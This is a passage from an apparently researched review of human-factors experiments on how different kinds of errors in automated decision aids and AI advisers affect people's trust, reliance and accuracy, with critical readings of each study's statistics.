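Operators might find a wrong rule more easily if they could read it. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor (2006) displayed an aid's algorithm to people playing a city simulation. Ninety students played the mayor of San Francisco and tried to make the population as healthy as possible by adding hospitals, housing and other facilities. Each of the aid's suggestions stayed on the screen for up to 30 seconds.

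One third of the students saw only the aid's suggestions. Another third also saw its reasoning as text, and the rest saw the reasoning as a diagram of how the city's properties affected one another. In each group, half the students had an aid with a 75% chance of picking a good suggestion, and half had one with a 25% chance. The screen showed how many errors the aid had made.

Everyone first practised with an aid that made no errors, so it isn't surprising that most ratings fell once the real game began. On a five-point scale, ratings of how reliable the aid seemed fell by 0.64 with the worse aid and 0.34 with the better one. The display had no significant effect on these ratings, but it did affect how understandable the aid seemed:

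| What students saw | Change in rated understandability | Change in personal attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | −0.49 | −0.59 |
| Suggestions and text | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| Suggestions and diagram | −0.40 | −0.13 |

The text did most to keep the aid understandable, and the diagram did most to preserve students' attachment to the aid, meaning how much they liked using it and would miss it. Neither display significantly changed their ratings of the aid's technical competence or their faith in it. These results differed from Oduor's prediction that the diagram would produce the most trust.

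The diagram may have helped students rely on the aid more selectively. Those who saw it took an average of 8.8 suggestions from the better aid and 5.9 from the worse one. In the other two groups, students took more suggestions on average from the worse aid, but the difference was not significant. The result for the diagram only just reached significance, however, and judging from the statistics, the analysis counted individual students more than once, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

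With the worse aid, students who often followed its suggestions and did little themselves had an average city health score of 38.4, while those who mostly ignored it and managed the city by hand scored 62.5. With the better aid, the corresponding scores were 54.7 and 44.9. These scores fit the idea that people do better when they match their reliance to the aid's quality. But the students chose how much to rely on the aid, so the ones who ignored the worse aid may simply have been better at the game.

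Oduor's experiment tested the effect of displaying an algorithm, but it provides little evidence about wrong rules in particular, because the aid used the same algorithm at both levels of reliability. Even a student who studied the text or the diagram carefully could not have learned from it why one aid gave more bad suggestions than the other.

### A rule that works on ordinary days

British railway signallers use a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes from the timetable and uses algorithms to decide which late train should go first. It acts by itself instead of giving advice, but signallers can overrule it. In *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson observed 21 signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes at a time and then gave them a questionnaire. All of them had used ARS for at least five years.

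The signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Its decision rule seems to work on ordinary days but not when traffic stops following the timetable. The study does not identify which step led to the poor decisions, so missing information about the disruption could also be the cause.

The signallers had a low opinion of ARS during disruption, but a signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observations. Otherwise they intervened briefly, by setting a route before ARS could or by switching it off for one section of track. They spent an average of 9% of their time on these interventions, ranging from 1% to 19%. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers learn in which situations they can trust the system and take over in the others. Lee and See call this specificity, and it requires knowing where the rule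 fails. The drawback is that signallers get the least help from the automation when they are busiest.

Signallers at the same workstation differed a good deal in how much they intervened, even when the traffic was nearly identical. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to other signallers, with the five who intervened most. The low interveners reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it works and why it makes its decisions, but the two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Laboratory studies usually find that competence and reliability matter most, but a safety-critical railway system has to be reliable before anyone may use it, so there is less variation in reliability to produce differences in opinion.

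The evidence for understanding is weaker than the study's title suggests, because nobody tested whether the signallers understood ARS. The low interveners were also more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although Balfe and colleagues state that it does not indicate which route it will set next. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from general goodwill towards the system.

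The 19 statements were also each tested against three kinds of behaviour, which makes 57 tests. Nine were significant, more than the three or so expected by chance, but it isn't clear which of the nine are real.

Even if understanding and intervention are related, it is unclear which affects the other. Signallers who understand ARS may see fewer reasons to step in, or those who step in often may do so because they have seen it make decisions they couldn't explain. Most of the observations were made during smooth running, so they don't show how understanding affects behaviour when the rule fits badly.

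### Right advice for the wrong reasons

A wrong rule often gives the right advice. If the hospital aid leaves out fever, a patient with all three signs gets 3 points instead of 4 and still sets off an alert. The alert is correct, so an operator would have reason to object only if they could see the calculation.

People may not object much even when they can see the reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the replies to this one would be:

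| Recommendation | Reason | Matches the person's values in |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | Decision and reason |
| Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | Decision only |
| Stay at home | A friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | Reason only |

People were asked which advisor they would consult about a similar decision. They chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their decision and their reasons 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time.

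The last two figures are the relevant ones for a wrong rule, because those advisors made the same recommendation and differed only in their reasons. The gap was about 2 percentage points, and about 5 points when people later chose advisors for new tasks without seeing replies first. Neither gap was significant. So when the recommendation suited their values, people showed no clear preference for an advisor with the right reasons. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's judgement made people examine its reasoning less closely, which may partly explain this.

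People chose the advisor that matched only the reasons about 10 points more often than the advisor that matched only the decision, which suggests that they paid some attention to reasons. But the two advisors differed in both respects, and some people may have chosen the first because they wanted to hear the case for the other option. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

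The study concerns advice about values, so its results may not carry over to operators. Its dilemmas had no correct answers, and a reason counted as "wrong" if it appealed to a value the person ranked lower. The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured instead of asking them. People chose between advisors in hypothetical situations, where following bad advice had no consequences.

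A nurse who accepts a correct alert from the faulty hospital aid still has reason to worry about its rule, because the same rule will give no alert for the next patient who has fast breathing, a fever and a normal pulse. Someone who goes to a party for the sake of their reputation, by contrast, may never have cause to regret their reasoning.

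## What have experiments found when they compare the kinds of fault directly?

Most of the experiments described so far used one kind of fault each. People searching for a hidden T, students supervising a space capsule and players reading swapped labels had different tasks and amounts of time, so differences in their behaviour could have many causes besides the fault. To isolate the effect of the fault, an experimenter has to vary the kind of fault within one task and randomly assign participants to each kind.

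The three faulty versions of the harbour aid could be used in such an experiment if each missed the same ten tankers, all travelling at 12 to 15 knots. Every group of operators would then get the same advice about every ship, so if one group trusted its aid less, the kind of fault would probably be why.

No known experiment directly compares all three kinds of fault, so the evidence comes from studies that cover only part of the comparison. Harris and colleagues, for example, compared two types of classification error. Studies comparing aids that inform with aids that recommend varied what the aid did, not which step failed.

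The display also matters a good deal. When the aid gets the same ships wrong in every group, the kind of fault can affect operators only through what the screen shows about how the aid works or what someone tells them about the cause.

### Unpredictable weather and a bad calculation

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments that differed in why a forecast was wrong. Students were given an automated forecast of the next day's snowfall and advised a school whether to close. The school was supposed to close if at least 6 inches fell. After each decision, the students learned how much snow had fallen. A forecast counted as wrong only if following it would have led to the wrong decision, and every wrong forecast was 2 inches off.

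Each student saw ten forecasts from a forecaster that gave only a figure and ten from another that also showed its raw data. The data appeared as icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, coloured red for heavy snow and black for light snow, and a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm to the school. Both forecasters were right 70% of the time for some students and 90% for the others.

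In the noisy-weather experiment, with 208 students, the raw data always matched the forecast. If the forecaster predicted 4 inches of snow and 6 fell, the icons had also indicated 4, so students could not have detected the error from the screen. In the miscalculation experiment, with 163 students, the raw data matched the snow that later fell. In the same case, the icons would have indicated 6 inches, and a student who read them correctly could have seen that the forecaster had miscalculated.

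The miscalculation resembles the wrong weight in the hospital aid, because the inputs were right but the formula that combined them was wrong. It isn't quite a rule error, since the forecaster only estimated the snowfall and the students applied the closing rule themselves. The errors caused by noisy weather involved no faulty step, unless missing information counts as a data error.

The table shows how the raw data changed students' responses to the forecasters that were right 70% of the time. Trust is in points on a six-point scale.

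| Effect of showing the raw data | Noisy weather | Miscalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Trust after each outcome | +0.33 | +0.52 |
| Final trust in the forecaster | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.45 |
| Odds of following the forecast | × 1.03 (not significant) | × 0.59 |
| Odds of a correct decision | × 0.71 | × 1.12 (not significant) |

Multiplying the odds by 0.59 would lower the share of forecasts a student follows from 85% to about 77%. With the 90% forecasters in the miscalculation experiment, the gain in final trust almost disappeared, and the raw data no longer had a significant effect on how often students followed the forecast.

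With the less reliable forecaster, students who could see evidence of miscalculation trusted it more but followed it less. Short suggests that they may have trusted the raw data more and the prediction less. Students rated their trust in the forecasts as a whole, so a single rating covered both the data and the prediction.

In the noisy-weather experiment, the raw data also raised trust, at least from one forecast to the next. Yet they could never expose a mistake, because the experiment was designed so that the data always matched the forecast. A student who took this match as confirmation was in effect counting the same evidence twice.

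#### Why the raw data did not help students catch errors

Students in the miscalculation experiment made no more correct decisions when the screen showed the evidence they needed than when it did not. This was partly because they did not know that one heavy-snow icon stood for 2–4 inches, two for 4–6, three for 6–8 and four for 8–10. Several said that the display confused them.

Even a student who knew the code could not have caught every error. Suppose the forecast is 6 inches, but 4 inches will fall and two of the signs point to heavy snow. Two signs fit both amounts, but the school should close for 6 inches and stay open for 4.

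The drop in accuracy in the noisy-weather experiment may have a duller explanation. Students were wary of forecasts close to 6 inches, where a small error would change the decision. Take an imaginary student who keeps the school open whenever the forecast is exactly 6 inches, follows every other forecast, and never looks at the raw data. The forecasts and outcomes that Short used would give this student the following scores:

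| Forecaster | Without raw data | With raw data |
|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 70% reliable | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The two sets of ten forecasts were different, so a student who ignored the raw data would still seem to have been harmed by them. The errors also differed in direction. The 90% forecaster's only mistake was a false alarm in the set without raw data and a miss in the set with them. Both experiments used the same sets, so the problem affects comparisons within each experiment more than comparisons between them.

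#### Comparing the two experiments

Students were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so differences between the groups could come from the students themselves. Short compared the experiments on five measures, and only final trust differed significantly. It was lower in the miscalculation experiment (p = 0.04), but one result at that level among five tests is weak evidence. Trust before decisions (p = 0.30), trust after outcomes (p = 0.51), following the forecast (p = 0.33) and accuracy (p = 0.07) did not differ significantly.

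That result is also hard to attribute to the kind of error. The lower trust seemed to come mainly from the forecasters that showed no raw data, although this pattern was not significant either (p = 0.12). Without raw data, the screens in the two experiments were identical, so students could not have known whether a wrong forecast came from the weather or the formula. The difference may be due to chance or to the students who happened to take part. The helpful raw data from one forecaster in the miscalculation experiment may also have made the other forecaster look worse.

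The experiments don't establish that people trust a forecaster less for miscalculating than for being unlucky. They give somewhat better evidence that seeing raw data can make people less willing to follow a forecast that disagrees with it, but the kind of error and the chance of seeing it changed at the same time, so either could explain the result.

Most students preferred forecasts that came with the data, both in the noisy-weather experiment (78%) and in the miscalculation experiment (84%). Most in each experiment also thought these forecasts were more accurate, though they were not. At 90% reliability, students in both experiments would have made more correct decisions by following every forecast.

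Short considers reliance well calibrated when people follow a forecaster about as often as it is right, so following 85% of the forecasts is too much if only 70% are right. This standard is questionable for people who can't tell good forecasts from bad. A student who followed 70% of those forecasts at random and reversed the rest would make the right decision only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for following them all.

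### A model that displays its first step

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested two concept bottleneck models with 705 people. These models display the features they detect as well as a final label. One model classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and the other classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows.

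Each model works in two steps. It first gives each of six features a value c between −1 (clearly absent) and 1 (clearly present). It then multiplies each value by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

For the birds, a score of zero or more means "Savannah" and a negative score means "Le Conte's". Here is an invented example with three features. A striped chest has a weight of 2, a white throat 1 and a warm-coloured chest −1. The model looks at a Savannah sparrow and fails to detect the stripes:

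2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.6 − 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2, so the label is "Le Conte's"

A user who can see the stripes clicks on that feature, which changes its value to 1:

2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 − 1 × (−0.2) = 2.8, so the label becomes "Savannah"

A wrong feature doesn't always lead to a wrong label. If the model had detected the stripes but missed the white throat, it might have calculated:

2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) − 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8, so the label is "Savannah"

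The advice is right here, but the user can see that the model has made a mistake on the way to it.

#### Four levels of help

Of the 705 people, 363 judged emails and 342 judged birds. In each task, one group had no help, a second saw only the model's label, and a third saw the label and the six features. A fourth group could also switch features on or off and see whether the label changed. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Nobody was told the right answers during the task.

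| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable features | 83% | 83% |

In the email task, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences among them. In the bird task, only the two groups that saw features did significantly better than the people who worked unaided. That unaided group is a slightly unreliable baseline, because 130 people assigned to it failed the attention checks, far more than in any other group, and Bogani and colleagues had to recruit replacements.

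When the model classified an email wrongly, people who saw only its label judged 55% of these emails correctly, while people who also saw fixed features judged 68% correctly. This is the clearest sign that features helped people resist bad advice, but the difference was only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047), and people with changeable features did not differ significantly from the label-only group.

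The bird task didn't show the same result. People with fixed features judged roughly 50% of the mislabelled birds correctly, compared with about 55% for people who saw only the label. These figures are approximate because they were calculated from rounded averages, but they don't suggest that fixed features helped.

#### Which step failed?

The bird model was right about 81% of test photographs when it detected the features itself. When the researchers gave it the true features instead, it was right about all of them, so its mistakes came from the detection step. Identifying the species from the true features was easy because the dataset records features by species rather than by photograph, so every Savannah sparrow had the same six values.

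The email model classified about 92% of test emails correctly on its own and about 93% when given the true features, so better detection would have prevented few of its mistakes. Most of them probably came from the second step, or from using only six features, which are not enough to identify every fraud. For example, the model may classify a fraudulent email with a calm business tone, no deadline and no attachment as legitimate even if it detects every feature correctly. This is similar to the error in the hospital aid's rule, which also left out a factor.

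In the bird task, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one feature and 79% when they changed none. In the email task, the figures were 82% and 83%. The difference between the models may explain these results, because correcting a feature can fix the label only if a wrong feature caused the mistake, which was usually the case with the birds but probably not with the emails.

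Bogani and colleagues offer a different explanation. People already felt fairly confident about emails, and the email features were matters of opinion. It is easier to settle whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email has an "operational tone". Both explanations fit the results, and the experiments can't distinguish between them because the two tasks differ in all of these respects.

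People could tell right features from wrong ones to some extent. They changed 33% of the wrong bird features and only 5% of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong features and 9% of the right ones. But they left most of the wrong features alone, and about a third of the people who could change features never did. Excluding those people, accuracy in the bird group that could change features rises to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). Some of that gain may reflect who chose to use the controls, since those people were probably more attentive.

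Showing the features did not significantly change overall trust in the model in either task. Among people who changed features, agreement that the model could outperform a novice was lower than in the label-only groups. This was one of eight statements about trust, and the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded people who had never used the controls.

#### Wrong features behind a right label

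The evidence mentioned earlier, that wrong features can lead people to reject a correct label, comes from the study's appendix on cases like the missed white throat.

This analysis covers only the birds because the researchers agreed too little about the emails to count the model's errors reliably. Two of them checked the features by hand and initially agreed on 90% of them for the birds but only 74% for the emails.

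For people who saw fixed features, each wrong feature multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time with one wrong feature and 82% with two. For people who could change the features, each wrong feature multiplied the odds by 1.21, a slight improvement.

These two effects differed significantly from each other (p = 0.042), but neither differed significantly from no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the fixed features runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so wrong features could have greatly reduced accuracy or even improved it. The analysis gives some evidence that people respond differently to visible mistakes when they can correct them. It doesn't establish that such mistakes lead people who can't correct them to reject good advice.

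Both groups judged birds from the same set of photographs, which strengthens the comparison. If the model made more feature errors on photographs that were hard for everyone, that difficulty would have affected both groups and could not easily explain the difference between them. However, no photograph had more than two wrong features, and Bogani and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and probably too small to detect the effect reliably.

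### Telling people why the aid failed

An experimenter can also keep the errors and the display the same and vary only the explanation people get for the errors. This avoids the difficulty in the snow experiments, where the kind of error and its visibility changed together. If everyone sees the same wrong advice, but some are told that a sensor failed and others that a programmer used the wrong formula, any difference in trust must come from the explanation.

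In *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), Bisantz and Seong varied the stated cause of an aid's failures and studied how it affected people's trust in the aid and their use of it. They also proposed a theoretical framework of the factors involved, and report that the results gave it some support. Their conclusion is fairly cautious and doesn't rank data, classification and rule errors by the harm they do.

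*Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) reports work done in 1996 and 1997 for a related project on decision aids in contests with an opponent. In such contests, sabotage is another possible cause of faults, and it can produce any of the three kinds. An opponent might feed false readings to a sensor, disguise a ship so that the classifier mislabels it, or alter a threshold in the software.

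The operator's best response to sabotage may also differ from the best response to an accident. A sensor that breaks by chance will produce some of its errors when they don't matter, but a saboteur can time a wrong reading to do the most damage. The aid's past reliability is then a poor guide to how it will perform when the saboteur acts.

Giving people any reason for an aid's errors seems to affect how much they rely on it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, summarises experiments in which people relied more on a simulated decision aid when they had reasons for its errors. This finding compares having a reason with having none, so it can't show whether people forgive a faulty sensor more readily than a faulty rule.

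Research on self-driving cars comes a little closer, though these cars act for people instead of advising them. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which the vehicle's own errors damaged trust more than errors from outside, such as other drivers' mistakes or problems with the road. Wrong rules and wrong classifications seem to count as the vehicle's own errors. Data errors are harder to place because, if fog blinds a camera, some passengers may blame the weather and others may blame the car for driving in fog with only a camera.

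All experiments of this type are limited because they test how people react after being told the cause of an error, while an operator at work often sees only the wrong advice and has to guess the cause. People who would forgive a sensor failure if they knew about it may never learn that the sensor failed.

### The comparisons side by side

The rows for the snow and concept experiments give the effects of showing the extra information, compared with showing only the forecast or the label. None of these rows compares people who were randomly assigned to different faults. Which step failed in the email task is inferred from the model's test scores.

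| Study | Step that failed | What people could see | Trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, noisy weather | None, or missing information | Raw data that matched the forecast | Higher for each forecast, but not at the end | No significant change | Lower, perhaps because of the choice of forecasts |
| Short, miscalculation | Calculation from correct data | Raw data that matched the actual snowfall | Higher for each forecast; higher at the end only at 70% reliability | Lower at 70% reliability | No significant change |
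| Bogani and colleagues, emails | Probably the step from features to label | Six detected features | No significant change overall | Less over-reliance with fixed features (68% right against 55% when the model was wrong) | No significant change overall |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | Detection of features | Six detected features | No significant change overall | Weak evidence that wrong features affect people less when they can change them | Significantly higher only among people who used the changeable features |
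| Bisantz and Seong | Varied by stated cause | An account of why the aid failed | Some support for the proposed framework | Some support for the proposed framework | – |

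## Why can faults that are equally frequent do different damage to trust?

Researchers have several explanations for why equal numbers of errors can do unequal damage to trust, and a rough formula helps to keep them apart:

loss of trust = n × d × w

Here n is the number of errors, d is the share the operator notices, and w is the average loss of trust per noticed error. The formula leaves out the trust an aid regains when it is right, and a tenth error may reduce trust less than the first. But if two aids make the same number of errors and one loses more trust, the difference must come from d or w.

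Some errors are easier to notice, which raises d. A noticed error may also reduce trust more (a higher w) if the case looked easy, if the operator expected the aid to be perfect, or if the operator blames the aid rather than something outside it.

### Noticeability

An operator who doesn't notice an error has no reason to lose trust over it. Operators also make the opposite mistake and take correct advice for wrong. If e is the share of the aid's outputs that are wrong, and s is the share of correct outputs that the operator thinks are wrong, then:

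perceived reliability = 1 − [e × d + (1 − e) × s]

In a hypothetical example, two aids are each wrong in 10% of cases. An operator who notices nine in ten of the first aid's errors and never doubts its correct advice will think it is 91% reliable. An operator who notices only one in ten of the second aid's errors will think it is 99% reliable. If the second operator also doubts a tenth of the correct advice, perceived reliability falls to 90%. This is the true figure, but the operator has missed nine in ten of the real errors and wrongly doubted an equal number of correct recommendations.

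*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates of an aid's reliability. Estimates are sensitive if they rise and fall with the aid's actual reliability, and calibrated if they are close to it. The study varies how long people use the aid and how noticeable its errors are.

The formula suggests that hidden errors should harm both. Suppose an aid's error rate rises from 10% to 30%. An operator who notices nine errors in ten, and never doubts correct advice, will think its reliability has fallen from 91% to 73%. An operator who notices only one in ten will think it has fallen from 99% to 97%, a drop that is easy to dismiss as bad luck. Using the aid for longer would make these estimates steadier, but it wouldn't correct them unless the operator also got better at spotting errors.

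*Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Dixon, 2006) reports three experiments in which people used automation prone either to misses or to false alarms. Errors of one type had some effects beyond how people responded to the matching output (alarms or silence). When Dixon made the errors less noticeable, these broader effects disappeared. This may be because a conspicuous error lowers people's opinion of the whole aid, while a less conspicuous one only changes how they respond to the kind of output that was wrong.

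In the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues, equally noticeable misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust but different effects on behaviour. So noticeability may explain much of why misses and false alarms affect trust differently, but not why they affect behaviour differently.

Differences in visibility can't be the whole explanation. The students in Kim and colleagues' simulated pharmacy task could see every error, yet false reassurance reduced their trust far more than a wrong label that came with a correct warning did. Those errors must have differed in w.

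### Ease of the failed case

If an aid fails on something the operator finds easy, the operator may conclude that it is incompetent and can't be trusted with harder cases either. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this idea in two target-detection experiments. In one, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the other, they compared an aid that failed only on difficult trials with one that failed on both easy and difficult trials, and also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

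In both experiments, people who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The loss of trust therefore spread to the cases where people most needed help. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), a highly reliable aid made people more accurate than they were alone on difficult tasks, but made no significant difference on easy ones. An error on an easy case may do little direct harm, because the operator can usually see the right answer, but it does harm later when it leads the operator to reject good advice on a difficult case.

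#### The diagram experiment

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this effect in a much larger experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The simplest diagrams had three connected boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

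People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and only those who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This makes it sensible to bid what the chance is worth. For someone who doesn't mind risk, that is 50 cents multiplied by the probability of success, so a bid of 35 cents implies that they see a 70% chance of success.

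The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Taken literally, these bids imply that people expected to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, although they had seen the tool succeed on 90%, 70% and 50% of its attempts. The low bids may still have been reasonable, because people had to write the new requests themselves and may have doubted their own skill or disliked the gamble.

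People who had seen the tool fail on the simplest diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for people who had seen it fail on the most complex ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.16), but this does not rule out an effect of how easy the diagrams were. Judging from the reported statistics, the data would also fit a true difference of 3 cents, which is about how much two more failures lowered the average bid.

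Two other results point weakly towards an effect. People's ratings of how useful AI is to them fell more after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test, or about 0.07 on a two-sided one). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. People who read or watch more about AI showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people with weaker expectations about AI may be more affected by errors that a human would not make.

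#### Why the results may differ

*Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018) points out that an aid's errors are usually more noticeable when the operator finds the task easy. Someone who sees an obvious target knows at once that the aid has missed it, but may never learn about a miss on a difficult trial. Noticeability also differed in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, where people overlooked many of the mistakes on impossible sentences. Anthis and colleagues removed this difference by showing everyone the result of each attempt and then the overall error rate. The effect of ease may be small once people notice errors on easy and difficult tasks equally often.

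The outcome measures also differed. Madhavan and colleagues looked at how people treated advice on difficult trials. Anthis and colleagues compared average bids across eight new diagrams, two fairly easy, four moderately difficult and two harder. Someone who concluded that the tool was bad only at simple diagrams would bid less for those and more for the complex ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

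Another difference is that people searching for targets do the aid's job themselves and can compare its answers with their own, while the people who watched the AI tool draw diagrams had no attempt of their own to compare. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image before they saw the aid's recommendation. A wrong recommendation reduced trust marginally more when they had been right on their own.

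Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation. They think that reliance depends partly on how clearly people can see where a tool fails, and that failures confined to the simplest diagrams form about as clear a pattern as those confined to the most complex ones. They propose testing this by making the tool fail on diagrams with an obscure feature, such as unusual characters in the labels.

#### Two crops and two sizes of error

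*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) complicates the idea that an AI system's failure on an easy task makes people distrust it on a hard one. The study's 611 participants played farmers who used three numbers to predict how much water two fictional crops would need. They received a simple rule for one crop, which made them fairly accurate, but had to work out a rule for the other from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system.

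The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, or it made systematic errors on one of them. If people judged each crop separately, its errors on one would not affect how often they delegated the other. In fact they did:

| Where the AI made systematic errors | Effect on delegating the other crop, where the AI was still the best option |
|---|---|
| The hard crop | People delegated the easy crop less |
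| The easy crop | People delegated the hard crop more |

This is nearly the reverse of what the ease explanation predicts. One plausible reason is that the two crops looked like separate jobs. A person who sees an AI fail at the job they can do themselves, and succeed at the one they can't, may think of it as a specialist whose skills complement their own. The target task was a single job, so failure on an easy trial looked more like incompetence.

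Erlei and colleagues also compared an AI that was nearly always slightly off with one that was occasionally very wrong. They found moderate evidence that people delegated the hard crop more often when the errors were small and constant. This may have had little to do with trust in the AI, because the pattern seemed to come from people's lower confidence in themselves when perfect predictions were extremely rare. People could therefore rely more on a speed sensor that is always slightly wrong than on one that occasionally gives a wild reading, but the experiment did not involve faulty inputs.

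### The expectation of perfect automation

People know that other people make mistakes, but they may expect machines to work perfectly. A machine's error would then contradict that expectation, while a colleague's error would not contradict what they expect of people. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) named this expectation of perfection the perfect automation schema. It implies that people will at first trust an aid more than a human adviser, but less once both have failed.

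In later experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions of it. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust, so an explanation can repair trust without bringing it closer to the aid's actual reliability.

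#### Newer tests with human experts

More recent experiments don't support the prediction that people forgive humans more easily. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave people advice on simulated medical X-rays and said it came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust fell when the advice became imperfect and recovered when it improved, but forgiveness after the errors did not differ between the three advisers. People trusted the expert most and the novice least, with the AI in between.

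Three earlier online experiments had similar results. They involved loan applications, X-rays and containers at a chemical plant, and each had about 270 to 280 people in the final analysis. Participants received ten recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. In the X-ray task, for example, the adviser put the share of potentially malignant tissue at 8% when it was 59%.

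On a scale from 0 to 100, people trusted the human 6 to 17 points more than the machines, and an error did not change this preference. They also did not seem to expect perfection. Participants in the X-ray task rated their adviser as 77% reliable on average, although it had been right in either nine or all ten cases and the instructions had described it as more than 90% reliable.

The choice of human adviser probably explains part of the conflict. Older studies often compared a machine with someone who had no special skill, while these three used an experienced colleague. Rieger and colleagues found that people did trust the AI more than a novice, so whether people initially trust the machine or the human more depends on who the human is. But the choice of adviser can't explain why people forgave the novice no more than the AI. People may also expect less of machines than they did twenty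 years earlier, though none of these experiments tested that.

In the three earlier experiments, the researchers excluded people who copied the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people were inattentive or trusted the adviser too much. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people who trusted their adviser most.

#### Expectations of one aid

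Comparing humans with machines also does not show whether expectations change how people react to different machines, or to different faults in one machine. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) comes closer to answering this. In that experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when reliability fell, as the perfect automation idea predicts, but also when it rose. Their high expectations seem to have made them more responsive to the aid's performance in general, not just harsher about its failures.

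A good track record can also make people slower to conclude that an aid has got worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. In a training phase, the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 cases its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, without any announcement, and people pressed a button when they thought it had declined. The fitted model implies these chances that a typical person would have pressed the button by the end:

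| Actual drop in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the better aid were less likely to report a 5-point drop, but they were also much less likely to report a drop that had not happened. Signal detection theory separates how well people can detect a drop (d′) from how much evidence they want before they report one (c). For a 5-point drop against no drop, d′ is about 1.0 for the aid that started at 75% and 1.5 for the one that started at 90%, while c is about 0 and 0.6 respectively. So people with the better aid wanted more evidence before they reported a drop, but they could tell a real drop from none more easily, probably because five extra errors stand out more against ten than against 25.

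This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single error destroys high expectations. It doesn't directly refute that idea, because people using an aid that is right 90% of the time have already seen that it isn't perfect, and pressing a button to report a decline is different from rating one's trust.

### Attribution of blame

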